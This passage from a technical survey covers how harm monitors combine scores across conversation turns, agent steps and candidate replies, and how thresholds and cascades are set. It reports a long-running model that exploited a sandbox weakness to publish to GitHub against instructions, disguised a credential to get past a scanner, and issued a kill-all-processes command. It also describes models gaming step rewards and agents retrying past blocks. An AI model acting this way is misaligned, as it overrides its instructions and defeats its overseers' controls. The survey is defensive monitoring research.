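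Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, filtered to remove any with a toxic turn. They are reasonable for measuring false alarms, and the 1.20% is the more informative of the two rates. But the attacks and harmless conversations came from different sources, so the test can't show how the rule would treat a real attack and a real harmless conversation that use similar language. The rule caught nothing in two outside collections of attacks written in innocuous language. Corll considers these attacks out of scope for phrase matching and excluded them from the main results.

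A further test used 60 conversations, all labelled harmless, each with one suspicious turn among three or four harmless ones. The rule flagged none of them. Its arithmetic almost guarantees this result, since a single match at 0.5 in four turns gives a score of only 0.61.

Corll reports tuning the settings on one part of the data and measuring final results on a separate fifth. However, the tuning results show the same 588 attacks, 10,066 harmless conversations and error rates as the final test. Both probably used the same data, which would make the published figures somewhat optimistic.

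The tuning results show how sensitive recall is to the fixed weights. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%. At 0.400, conversations in which every turn matched a category with a weight of 0.3 scored exactly 0.7, so they all crossed the threshold at once.

### Learning the combination

A developer can train a model to combine the turns instead of choosing a formula. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 278 million parameters first summarizes each message as a list of 768 numbers. A smaller network then compares these summaries with one another, and can also use the individual tokens of any message, to give the conversation one score.

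When a new message arrives, the system encodes only that message and reruns the smaller network. It keeps at most 256 tokens of each message and only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 exchanges.

Hu and colleagues trained the system on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, 5,856 of them attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model they used as a general-purpose judge, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

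They also replaced the second level with a plain average of the summaries, followed by a linear classifier. As with linear probes, this is equivalent to averaging the messages' logits, so it was a direct test of the mean:

| Second level | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Comparison of summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Access to tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
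| Average of summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing summaries accounts for most of the improvement in recall, which fits the idea that the relation between messages matters. Access to the tokens then removes nearly half of the false alarms. Hu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the average to dilution. This is only part of the explanation, because the complete network can also recognise combinations of messages, which no weighting of separate scores can do.

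The comparison with Claude is less convincing because Hu and colleagues' system could have learned the style of the collections used in the test, an advantage Claude did not have. Language models generated about 55% of the test attacks, and two collections of ordinary conversations supplied 70% of the harmless examples. The training data covered similar kinds of attack and included several of the same harmless sources. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and added generated harmless conversations that resemble attacks, but these steps may not have prevented the system from learning those styles.

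Hu and colleagues explain how to rescore a conversation after each message and stop at the first score above the threshold, but the error rates in their main results come from scoring each whole conversation once. As with streamed replies, the false positive rate when rescoring after each message would be at least 2.8% and probably higher.

Differences between collections of conversations can make a test almost meaningless. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik found that in one version of CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, every conversation labelled as gradual escalation had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so counting the messages separated the two classes perfectly. They therefore built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight turns and each attack has a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

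The paper's own monitor, CRA-Net, is a network of about 52,000 parameters that takes eight numbers per turn, including measures of how far the subject has moved from the opening, how much sensitive information the model has revealed about people and organisations, and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer. Training gives every turn the conversation's label but weights later turns more heavily in the loss, because evidence should have built up by then.

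A fixed weighted sum of the three main signals had an AUROC of only about 0.60 on the first version of the benchmark. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik report that the learned combination, CRA-Net, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.919 on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user messages. However, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard that read the full transcript reached 0.997, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 model reached 0.695. Here too, the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections.

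On this evidence, a good classifier that rereads the conversation is the better choice when the operator has enough compute to run it. CRA-Net needs much less compute, but it generalises poorly to new kinds of attack. When the researchers trained it on four kinds and tested it on a fifth, its average AUROC fell to 0.647.

### Gradual emotional harm

Some harm develops without any forbidden request. A chatbot may agree with a lonely user's dark thoughts in reply after reply until the user is much worse off. Park and colleagues designed GAUGE, the emotion-lexicon monitor described earlier, for this kind of escalation.

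GAUGE learns a reference pattern from DiaSafety, a collection of about 10,000 dialogues in which the danger usually depends on context. For each training reply, it averages the probabilities the model gave to the lexicon's words. It then moves the reference pattern towards the averages of harmful replies and away from those of safe ones. A new reply's score measures how closely its average matches the reference pattern. The calculation reuses probabilities the model has already computed, and it added 2 to 3% to the running time.

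GAUGE's AUROC of 0.67 comes from the parts of DiaSafety's test set that concern emotional and mental health. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.59 on the same parts. GAUGE's F1 score of 0.64 means little here because HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, scored 0.63 while ranking the dialogues no better than chance.

Another test used 299 prompts from MinorBench, a collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse when the user is a child. GAUGE missed 18 of them, while Llama Guard 3 missed 291. The reported comparison contains no harmless prompts, so GAUGE may have done well partly by flagging almost everything. Llama Guard 3 follows a general safety policy, which permits many things unsuitable for children.

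Neither experiment measures escalation over a conversation. GAUGE averages over the tokens of one reply, and Park and colleagues did not combine scores from successive replies. A builder could feed GAUGE's scores into a cumulative sum, but the researchers acknowledge that a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" can score high because it contains words for negative emotions. The builder would have to deal with this first. Random errors partly cancel out over 20 turns, but an error that recurs in every supportive reply adds up, so the sum could flag the most caring conversations.

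### When a score should fade or reset

A monitor whose total score only grows will eventually flag any long enough conversation. If harmless turns score 0.05 each, the sum reaches 8 after 160 turns, the same as 20 turns at 0.4. The monitor therefore has to discount old evidence, and each way of doing so misses some harm.

The cumulative sum subtracts a fixed amount each turn. The first conversation in the worked example ends with a total of 2.0, and seven more turns scored 0 would bring it back to 0. If suspicious turns scored 0.4 alternate with harmless turns scored 0, the total never exceeds 0.1, however long the conversation continues.

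Exponential fading multiplies the total by a factor γ before adding the new score:

$$A_t = \gamma A_{t-1} + x_t$$

With γ = 0.9, evidence loses half its weight in about seven turns. If every turn scores *x*, the total approaches *x*/(1 − γ), which is 4.0 for a score of 0.4 and 2.5 for a score of 0.25. A threshold of 3 therefore flags a conversation with a constant score of 0.4 at turn 14, but never flags one with a constant score of 0.25. A larger γ raises this limit but also makes a false alarm affect the total for longer.

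How quickly a score should fade depends on what it measures. Scores for a user's anger or distress, or for a model giving way to pressure, can fade within a few turns, because the user may calm down and the model may go back to refusing. Scores for dangerous information the user has obtained should last longer. If a user obtained half of a dangerous procedure in turn 5, that half is still useful in turn 80, whatever the conversation was about in between.

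Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik suggest letting older disclosures fade in long conversations, while keeping in memory the people and organisations with the most sensitive information. Fading limits storage and reflects recent exposure, but it makes a monitor weaker against someone who assembles a profile slowly. A monitor can instead keep the text of a few earlier turns that might later form part of something harmful, and show them to the classifier with each new turn. This avoids keeping an ever-growing total or rereading the whole conversation, but it only works if the monitor recognises which turns to keep when they occur.

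A reset is the most abrupt way to discard earlier evidence. The system of Hu and colleagues has a 24-message limit that acts as a reset, because a request in the opening drops out of the input after about 12 exchanges. Starting every new conversation at zero has a similar effect, because a user can spread a project over several sessions without building up a score in any of them. Carrying the score over prevents this, but then an alarming novel that someone edited on Monday raises the score for their chemistry homework on Friday, and the operator has to store more about each user.

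Resetting the score makes sense after a reviewer has read a conversation and found it harmless, since otherwise the next mild turn would trigger another alarm. The monitor should still keep a record of the review and the turns it covered, because if the conversation later becomes dangerous, details that looked innocent at first may turn out to be part of the danger.

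## Combining scores for agent steps and for competing candidates

As with a long conversation, a monitor scores many parts of an AI agent's run, and the operator needs one verdict on the whole. But an agent's steps also have consequences outside the text, such as a deleted file or a sent message. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks like routine office work, but together they expose a confidential document.

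The order of the steps can also matter. An agent that backs up a database and then deletes the original may be doing what the user asked. If it deletes the database first, there is nothing left to back up. Suppose a classifier scores each action without its context and gives the backup a 2% probability of harm and the deletion 30%. The mean, the maximum and noisy-OR then give both sequences the same score, because these rules don't depend on order. To tell the sequences apart, the classifier has to score the deletion together with the steps before it.

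A verdict at the end of a run comes too late to prevent harm, so the monitor has to judge each action before the agent carries it out, with less evidence than a reviewer of the finished run would have.

### Product, minimum and last step

Most research on turning step scores into one verdict comes from work on math problems. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several solutions or to reward a language model during training.

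*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two early approaches. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps, and multiplied the step scores to rate a solution. Math-Shepherd later replaced the human labels with sampled completions, much as StreamGuard does for unfinished replies, and labeled each step by how many completions reached the right answer. According to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), work of this kind has typically rated a solution by its lowest step score. A third option is to use only the last step's score.

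Three invented solutions show how the rules differ. Each score is the estimated probability that a step is correct:

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9 steps at 0.99 and one in the middle at 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 40 steps at 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Many small doubts can lower the product as much as one large doubt, so the product penalises long solutions. The minimum counts only the weakest step. The last-step rule ranks highest the one solution with a clear weak point. For harm, multiplying the safety scores corresponds to combining the harm scores with noisy-OR, and taking the minimum safety score corresponds to taking the maximum harm score.

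How to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, multiplying them makes sense. But a model trained on labels from sampled completions learns to estimate the chance that the whole solution will succeed. If that estimate is 0.5 at each of three steps, the product is 0.125, even though the estimated chance of success is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for such models, because it already takes the earlier steps into account.

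The same reasoning applies to monitors that forecast harm. The latest forecast is a better summary than noisy-OR, which would count the same risk again at every step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules by having a language model with 7 billion parameters write eight solutions to each problem in seven collections. Each process reward model then picked one solution. The table shows the average percentage of picks with the right final answer:

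| Process reward model | Source of step labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Sampled completions | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Sampled completions | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled completions, checked by a language model | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

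The differences between rules are small and only partly support the recommendation. Using the last step's score worked best for one of the two models trained purely on sampled completions and worst for the other. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the three rules came within 0.2 points of each other for both of these models. Better labels made a larger difference. When the step scores were multiplied, the model trained on checked labels scored 3.3 points higher than the similar model trained on unchecked ones.

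How well a model picks solutions is also a poor guide to how accurately it scores steps. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 860,000 solutions with sampled labels and another on about 264,000 with human labels. The model trained on sampled labels picked slightly more right answers (65.9% versus 64.9%). But on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, its average F1 score was only 40.1%, versus 56.5% for the model trained on human labels. In several published models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. This suggests that they mainly judged the answer, much as Jia and colleagues' model did with maximum pooling.

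### Training on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues studied using step scores as rewards to train the model that writes the solutions. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, but developers usually judge a finished solution by its lowest step score.

Suppose a solution has three planning steps, each with a reward of 0.8, and one wrong calculation with a reward of −0.6. The sum is 1.8. Three more planning steps raise the sum to 4.2 without correcting the calculation, while the minimum stays at −0.6. In the experiments, models trained on the summed rewards learned to plan without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once.

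Cheng and colleagues replaced each reward *r*ₜ with a weighted version:

$$r_t^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/\tau}}\;r_t$$

Here *n* is the number of steps. The weighted rewards add up to a softmax-weighted average that gives the lowest scores the most weight, and a low temperature τ brings this total close to the minimum score. Models trained with this change matched the performance of models trained on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

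Using the minimum still leaves some bad incentives. In the invented solution, leaving out the wrong calculation raises the sum to 2.4 and the minimum to 0.8. Cheng and colleagues report that models exploited the scores by, among other things, writing solutions with only one step or none. The researchers got their best results by adding checked answers for 10% of the problems.

These experiments trained the model being scored, whereas a monitor usually only scores its outputs. The results matter for safety if a developer also uses a monitor's scores to train an agent. Adding up the safety scores would then let many harmless steps compensate for a harmful one.

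### What carries over to harm

The main lesson for harm monitors is to choose a combining rule that fits what the step scores mean. Multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions, and length causes a similar problem in harm monitors, where noisy-OR gave false alarms on long texts.

Scoring by the weakest step suits mathematical proofs better than agent runs. A proof is valid if every step is valid, but an agent's run can be harmful even though each action would be acceptable in another context. There is also no answer key for checking whether the agent had permission.

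A late verdict also matters more for agent steps than for competing candidates. Someone who chooses among eight solutions can discard the seven worst and lose only computing time, but an operator can't discard a payment the agent has already made. An agent can sometimes undo a mistake, though, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. Taking the minimum would still give that run the score of its worst step, which is appropriate for an alarm but less so for judging the damage afterwards.

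Developers have since built process reward models for agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) mentions Web-Shepherd, which was trained on annotated website runs, and AgentPRM, which scores each step's promise and progress. The paper also cites evidence from mathematics that trained process reward models, when used outside their training distribution, did worse than prompted general-purpose models. A harm monitor could have the same weakness when an agent gets a new tool.

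### From step scores to a run-level alarm

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn the scores of any step-level classifier into an alarm for the whole run. Their aim was to detect runs that will fail at their task, not harmful ones. After each step, they estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

$$M_t=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

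Here *g*ₜ is the estimated probability of success given all the scores up to step *t*, and π is the share of runs that succeed. If 80% of runs succeed, the ratio is 4 when *g*ₜ falls to 0.5 and 16 when it falls to 0.2.

This is the likelihood ratio from Wald's sequential test. The method estimates *g*ₜ with a small classifier that takes the whole sequence of scores, rather than multiplying a separate ratio for each step, so it doesn't assume that steps are independent. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) likewise updates the probability that an agent's answer is correct as each step adds evidence.

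Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest ratio in each of a set of successful runs, then set the alarm threshold near the top of these values. The false positive rate then applies to each run as a whole, however many times the monitor checks it. To keep this rate below 1% with 95% confidence, they need at least 299 successful runs. The guarantee assumes that future successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

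For a harm monitor, harmless runs would take the place of successful ones. The false-alarm guarantee would need only harmless runs, which are plentiful, but estimating the ratio would also require harmful runs. If attackers change their methods, the monitor could miss most attacks while still meeting the guaranteed false positive rate.

Lin and colleagues' monitor, DreamGuard, uses a similar threshold for safety. Before each action, a small neural network estimates two scores: the probability that the action is hazardous and the risk that the run is heading towards a hazard. The training target for the risk score is highest just before the first hazardous step and declines exponentially for earlier steps. The monitor smooths the risk score with an exponential moving average and a window mean, then combines these two averages with the hazard probability using a weighted noisy-OR.

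The two averages contain much of the same evidence, so noisy-OR counts some of it twice. If both averages are 0.3 and the hazard probability is 0.1, noisy-OR with all weights set to 1 gives 0.56. Lin and colleagues set the threshold on the combined score, which compensates for this inflation on average but not necessarily in every run.

They trained the monitor and set its threshold on separate parts of SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up gradually. They then used the same threshold on three other collections:

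| Collection | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, held-out runs | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

A threshold that seemed safe on one collection therefore stopped nearly a third of harmless runs on another. The 3.7% false positive rate is itself uncertain, because the published rates of all seven monitors on SafetyDrift are consistent with a test of only 27 safe runs. If so, 3.7% would be a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 19%.

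The monitor intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift and 34.8% on ASSE-Security, where hazards are more immediate. Removing the smoothing on ASSE-Security lowered the share of unsafe runs flagged from 77.2% to 70.1% and raised the false positive rate per run from 9.8% to 10.9%. This is direct evidence that combining step scores over time can help detect harm, though it comes from only one collection.

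A small network is also faster. DreamGuard needed about 25 milliseconds per check, while two of the monitors that relied on a language model's reasoning took more than five seconds per check on every collection. If each step is checked, an agent that takes 200 steps would wait about five seconds in total for DreamGuard and more than a quarter of an hour for either of the other two.

### Do step and run verdicts agree?

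Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tested the same monitors on complete runs and on single proposed actions. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent:

| Monitor | Complete runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| ShieldAgent | 79.4 | 65.5 |
| TS-Guard | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model | 84.4 | 83.3 |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent did much better on complete runs, while TS-Guard did much better on single steps. An operator who chose a monitor by its score on complete runs could therefore get one that is poor at blocking actions. TS-Guard's lead may be partly due to the tests, because its creators also built both step-level benchmarks.

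There is little evidence on how often step and run verdicts agree. The table doesn't show this, because its two columns use different benchmarks. Measuring agreement would require step and run labels for the same runs, and a count of the harmful runs in which no single step deserved a flag.

There is some evidence that step labels improve run verdicts. To train StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues generated groups of runs that begin the same way. In one version the agent takes a harmful action, in another it refuses, and in a third it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. When they added labels for unfinished runs but kept the number of training examples the same, accuracy on complete runs rose from 80.4% to 83.8%.

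Errors on single steps add up over a run. In one analysis, TS-Guard classified 94.4% of safe actions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly block at least one action in 44% of harmless ten-step runs. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistaken block. With StepGuard in place on two collections of tool-use tasks, the average success rate of attacks fell by 77.3%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, a third collection, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

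Run-level labels are uncertain too. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, two people independently judged each of 160 complete runs and agreed on 128 (80%). GPT-5.4, the automatic judge, matched 78.1% of the individual human labels and 85.2% of the labels on which both people agreed. A rule for combining step scores can't be expected to match run labels much more closely than careful people match each other.

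### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff's use of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

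In another case, a scanner blocked an action because it contained an access credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

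OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI's account gives no detection or false positive rates. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, and OpenAI had also retrained it to remember instructions better in long runs.

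The severity judgements also deserve some caution. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. A developer who grades misses by their outcome will count it as minor, although the same command could cause serious damage another time.

The account is therefore good evidence that long runs create failures that checks on single actions miss, but weak evidence about how well a run-level monitor catches them. It also doesn't specify whether the monitor combines step scores or produces a single judgement from the whole record.

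### Several candidates, one reply

The steps of a run happen one after another, but some systems generate several candidates for the same decision. A chatbot may write 16 replies and deliver one. If each reply is harmful with probability 2%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is:

$$1-(1-0.02)^{16}\approx 28\%$$

Replies to the same request are rarely independent. If 2% of requests always produced harmful replies and the rest never did, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply to a request would be 2%, however many replies the system sampled.

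If the replies are independent, 28% is the chance that at least one of the 16 is harmful, but the user's risk depends on which reply the system delivers. If it picks at random, the user has a 2% chance of receiving a harmful reply. If it uses a helpfulness score that always ranks detailed, harmful answers highest, the risk rises to 28%. A perfect harm classifier would reduce the risk almost to zero, because the system would deliver a harmful reply only if all 16 were harmful.

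The operator should therefore judge the chosen reply when deciding whether to deliver it. Refusing whenever any candidate is harmful would block 28% of requests in this example, even though nearly all of them have at least 15 harmless replies. A verdict on the whole set makes sense if the user can see every candidate. It can also help reviewers assess the request, since ten harmful replies out of 16 suggest a problem with the request itself.

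Unlike competing candidates, passages picked out of a long document all reach the user. One harmful passage makes the document harmful, so taking the maximum score is a natural rule. However, its false alarms increase with the number of passages, as they do with the number of tokens.

### How selection favours errors

A system that delivers the reply with the lowest harm score tends to choose replies whose harm the classifier has underestimated. Suppose all 16 replies to a request are harmful, and their logits vary randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 0, the classifier catches 84% of such replies. But the lowest of the 16 scores averages about −0.8, and the classifier catches only 6% of the replies selected this way.

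This calculation assumes independent, normally distributed errors. If the classifier makes the same error about the subject in every reply, sampling more replies doesn't raise the chance of an error. Real errors are probably partly correlated, since the candidates answer the same request in different words.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest harm score can still reduce harm when most candidates are harmless. Suppose a classifier gives its lowest possible score to 30% of harmless replies and 1% of harmful ones. If 2% of all replies are harmful, only 0.07% of the replies with that score are harmful. But if a request makes 90% of replies harmful, the figure rises to 23%. Selection is therefore less reliable on requests that tend to produce harmful replies, which are the ones that worry operators most.

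Zhang and colleagues' results on math problems show the limits of choosing by score. When they increased the number of candidates from eight to 64 on two collections, GaoKao 2023 and OlympiadBench, the average share of problems with at least one right answer among the candidates rose from 70% to 80%, but the share for which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B picked a right answer rose only from 61% to 64%. On a third collection, both this model and a majority vote did worse with 64 candidates, which suggests that something else also changed between the experiments.

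They also found that many solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among such solutions in ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located the error in only 13.9% on average, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 53.9%. A test that checks only the final answer of the selected solution counts these misses as successes, so it makes the process reward model look better than it is.

These experiments measured mathematical correctness, so they don't show how much selection weakens a harm monitor. A developer has to measure this on the system's own candidates. The test should run the whole selection procedure and count the harmful replies it delivers, because error rates measured on randomly chosen replies can be far too low. It also helps to check the selected reply with a classifier that was not used in the selection and makes different mistakes.

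Agents can create the same problem by retrying. If a monitor blocks 95% of attempts at a harmful action and its errors are independent, at least one of 20 attempts gets through 64% of the time. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, kept looking for a way around its sandbox. A run-level monitor can count blocked attempts and pause the agent after a few. A harmless agent may also retry after a mistaken block, so a person should review the paused run before anyone ends it.

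## Setting thresholds and passing cases to a second classifier

A combined score leads to action only when it crosses a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how badly the action would affect a harmless user. If no single threshold gives acceptable error rates, the operator can send doubtful cases to a second, more accurate classifier.

### From a false-alarm budget to a threshold

The operator first chooses the action and the unit it applies to, then sets a budget, the share of harmless units that the action may affect by mistake. The operator then runs the complete monitor on a large sample of harmless traffic, using the deployed aggregation rule and stopping condition, and records one score per unit. The threshold is the score that only the budgeted share of these units exceeds.

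If a monitor may refuse at most 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the operator can set its threshold by scoring 100,000 harmless exchanges and sorting them by score. For a streaming monitor, an exchange's score is the highest running score it reached at any token. Fifty exchanges may exceed the threshold, so the operator sets it just below the 50th highest score. Because of sampling error, the true rate of false refusals could be between about 0.04% and 0.07%. With only 10,000 exchanges, the threshold would depend on the top five scores, and the true rate could be between 0.02% and 0.12%. The sample should come from many users, because one toxicologist could supply most of the high scores. It should also match live traffic in length, because false alarms are more common in longer texts.

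Real traffic also includes some harmful exchanges, which collect at the top of the ranking. If one exchange in a sample of 100,000 is harmful, it hardly affects a threshold based on the top 50. But at a budget of 0.001%, the threshold would depend on the single highest score, which might belong to the harmful exchange. Someone therefore has to read the top-ranked exchanges before settling on a strict threshold.

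This procedure needs no harmful examples, but the operator needs them afterwards to measure how much harm the monitor catches at the chosen threshold. If it catches too little, the operator can improve the classifier or switch to a milder action that justifies a larger budget.

A false-flag budget set per exchange doesn't carry over to whole conversations. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, about 1% of harmless 20-exchange conversations contain a false flag if errors are independent. If false flags cluster, so that an affected conversation contains five on average, the share is 0.2%. To flag only 0.05% of these conversations, an operator therefore needs a rate per exchange of about 0.0025% if errors are independent, or 0.0125% if they cluster this way. It is easier to sort harmless conversations by their highest score and choose the threshold that only 0.05% of them exceed.

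One score can also trigger several actions, each with its own threshold. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence for software that connects language models to outside tools. According to the documentation described in the paper, the defence sends a request for review at a score of 0.36 and blocks it at 0.49.

### What a flag is worth when harm is rare

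Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Among 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

$$\frac{90}{90+5{,}000} \approx 1.8\%$$

This may be acceptable for blocking. A harmless user loses one answer in 2,000, and the operator stops nine harmful exchanges in ten.

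Human review is much harder to justify at this threshold. If the service handles 10 million exchanges a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing the flags would take about 424 hours a day, or 53 full-time reviewers, to find 90 harmful exchanges. The operator could review only the highest-scoring exchanges or use another classifier to filter the flags first.

Suspending accounts at the first flag would be indefensible, because about 98 of every 100 flags would be wrong. For 90% of flags to be correct while the monitor still caught the same share of harmful exchanges, it could flag only one in every million harmless ones. In practice, a threshold that strict would also miss more harm.

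A second test can achieve more than a stricter threshold. Each flag multiplies the odds of harm by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800. If a second test with the same error rates confirmed the flag, and the two tests' errors were independent, the odds of harm would be about 32 to 1, so 97% of confirmed flags would be correct. A second flag from the same classifier on the same account is much weaker evidence, because false flags cluster on the same people.

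### A fixed budget or a weighted error

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published two different ways of choosing a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues usually set the threshold to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, which let them compare all their classifiers at the same rate. On live traffic, the three systems set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries, so the WildChat rate was the right order of magnitude but not exact.

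WildChat works well for setting the threshold of a weapons monitor because very few of its conversations concern weapons, but it is less suitable for a monitor that covers every kind of harm. *PGuard* treats WildChat as benign traffic, but at the same thresholds, one version of its monitor flagged 7.14% of WildChat queries and only 0.37% of those in Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions. The most likely reason is that WildChat contains many requests, such as those for sexual content, that a general monitor is supposed to flag. An operator who chose a threshold that flags only 0.1% of this traffic would set it far too high.

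*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has no fixed budget. Its researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *eᵢ* is the error rate on dataset *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. According to the paper's list of datasets, the data for choosing thresholds contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected the final comparison of monitors but not their thresholds.

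For example, suppose one threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and misses 20% of attacks, while a lower one gives 0.7% and misses 12%. Ignoring the common divisor, the weighted errors are 50 × 0.1 + 5 × 20 = 105 and 50 × 0.7 + 5 × 12 = 95, so this method selects the lower threshold. A fixed false positive budget of 0.1% would require the higher one.

These weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss, but they apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, the weights imply:

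$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} = \frac{1-\pi}{10\,\pi}$$

These weights make one missed attack count as much as about 10,000 false alarms if one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, and about 100 if one in 1,000 is. Before copying the weights, an operator should calculate this ratio for its own traffic.

The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the monitors missed too many attacks. The change had a large effect on the rolling-attention probe:

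| Test | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The weights can also change which monitor ranks higher. The researchers prompted two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the same texts. The models gave verdicts directly, with no threshold to adjust, so their error rates were the same under both weightings. When misses had a weight of 5, Flash had the lower weighted error (2.04% against 2.21% for Pro). When misses had a weight of 1, Pro had the lower weighted error (0.94% against 1.32% for Flash). Applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives different totals, such as 3.1% instead of 2.04% for Flash, but the ranking still reverses.

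A fixed budget is easier to explain to users and product managers, because they know in advance how many harmless requests the system will refuse. A weighted error makes the trade-off explicit, but the false positive rate then depends on the classifier.

### Cascades with one or two thresholds

A cascade is a cheap classifier that screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. In the simplest version, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, the first stage has one threshold. Anything below it counts as harmless, and the second stage decides the rest. The average cost is:

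$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the amounts of compute the two stages use, and *f* is the share of traffic that reaches the second. For example, if the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model, the second classifier uses as much as the guarded model, and the probe escalates 5% of traffic, the cascade uses 5.1% as much. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that their best cascades cut the compute used for classification by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. Their compute figures for probes are only illustrative, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the models.

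With one threshold, the second classifier receives only the cases the probe scores above it, so it can overrule the probe's false alarms but can't catch attacks the probe missed. If the threshold is so high that the probe escalates only 0.1% of traffic, the cascade may do worse than the probe would alone with a lower threshold.

A cascade with two thresholds lets the first stage make decisions at both extremes:

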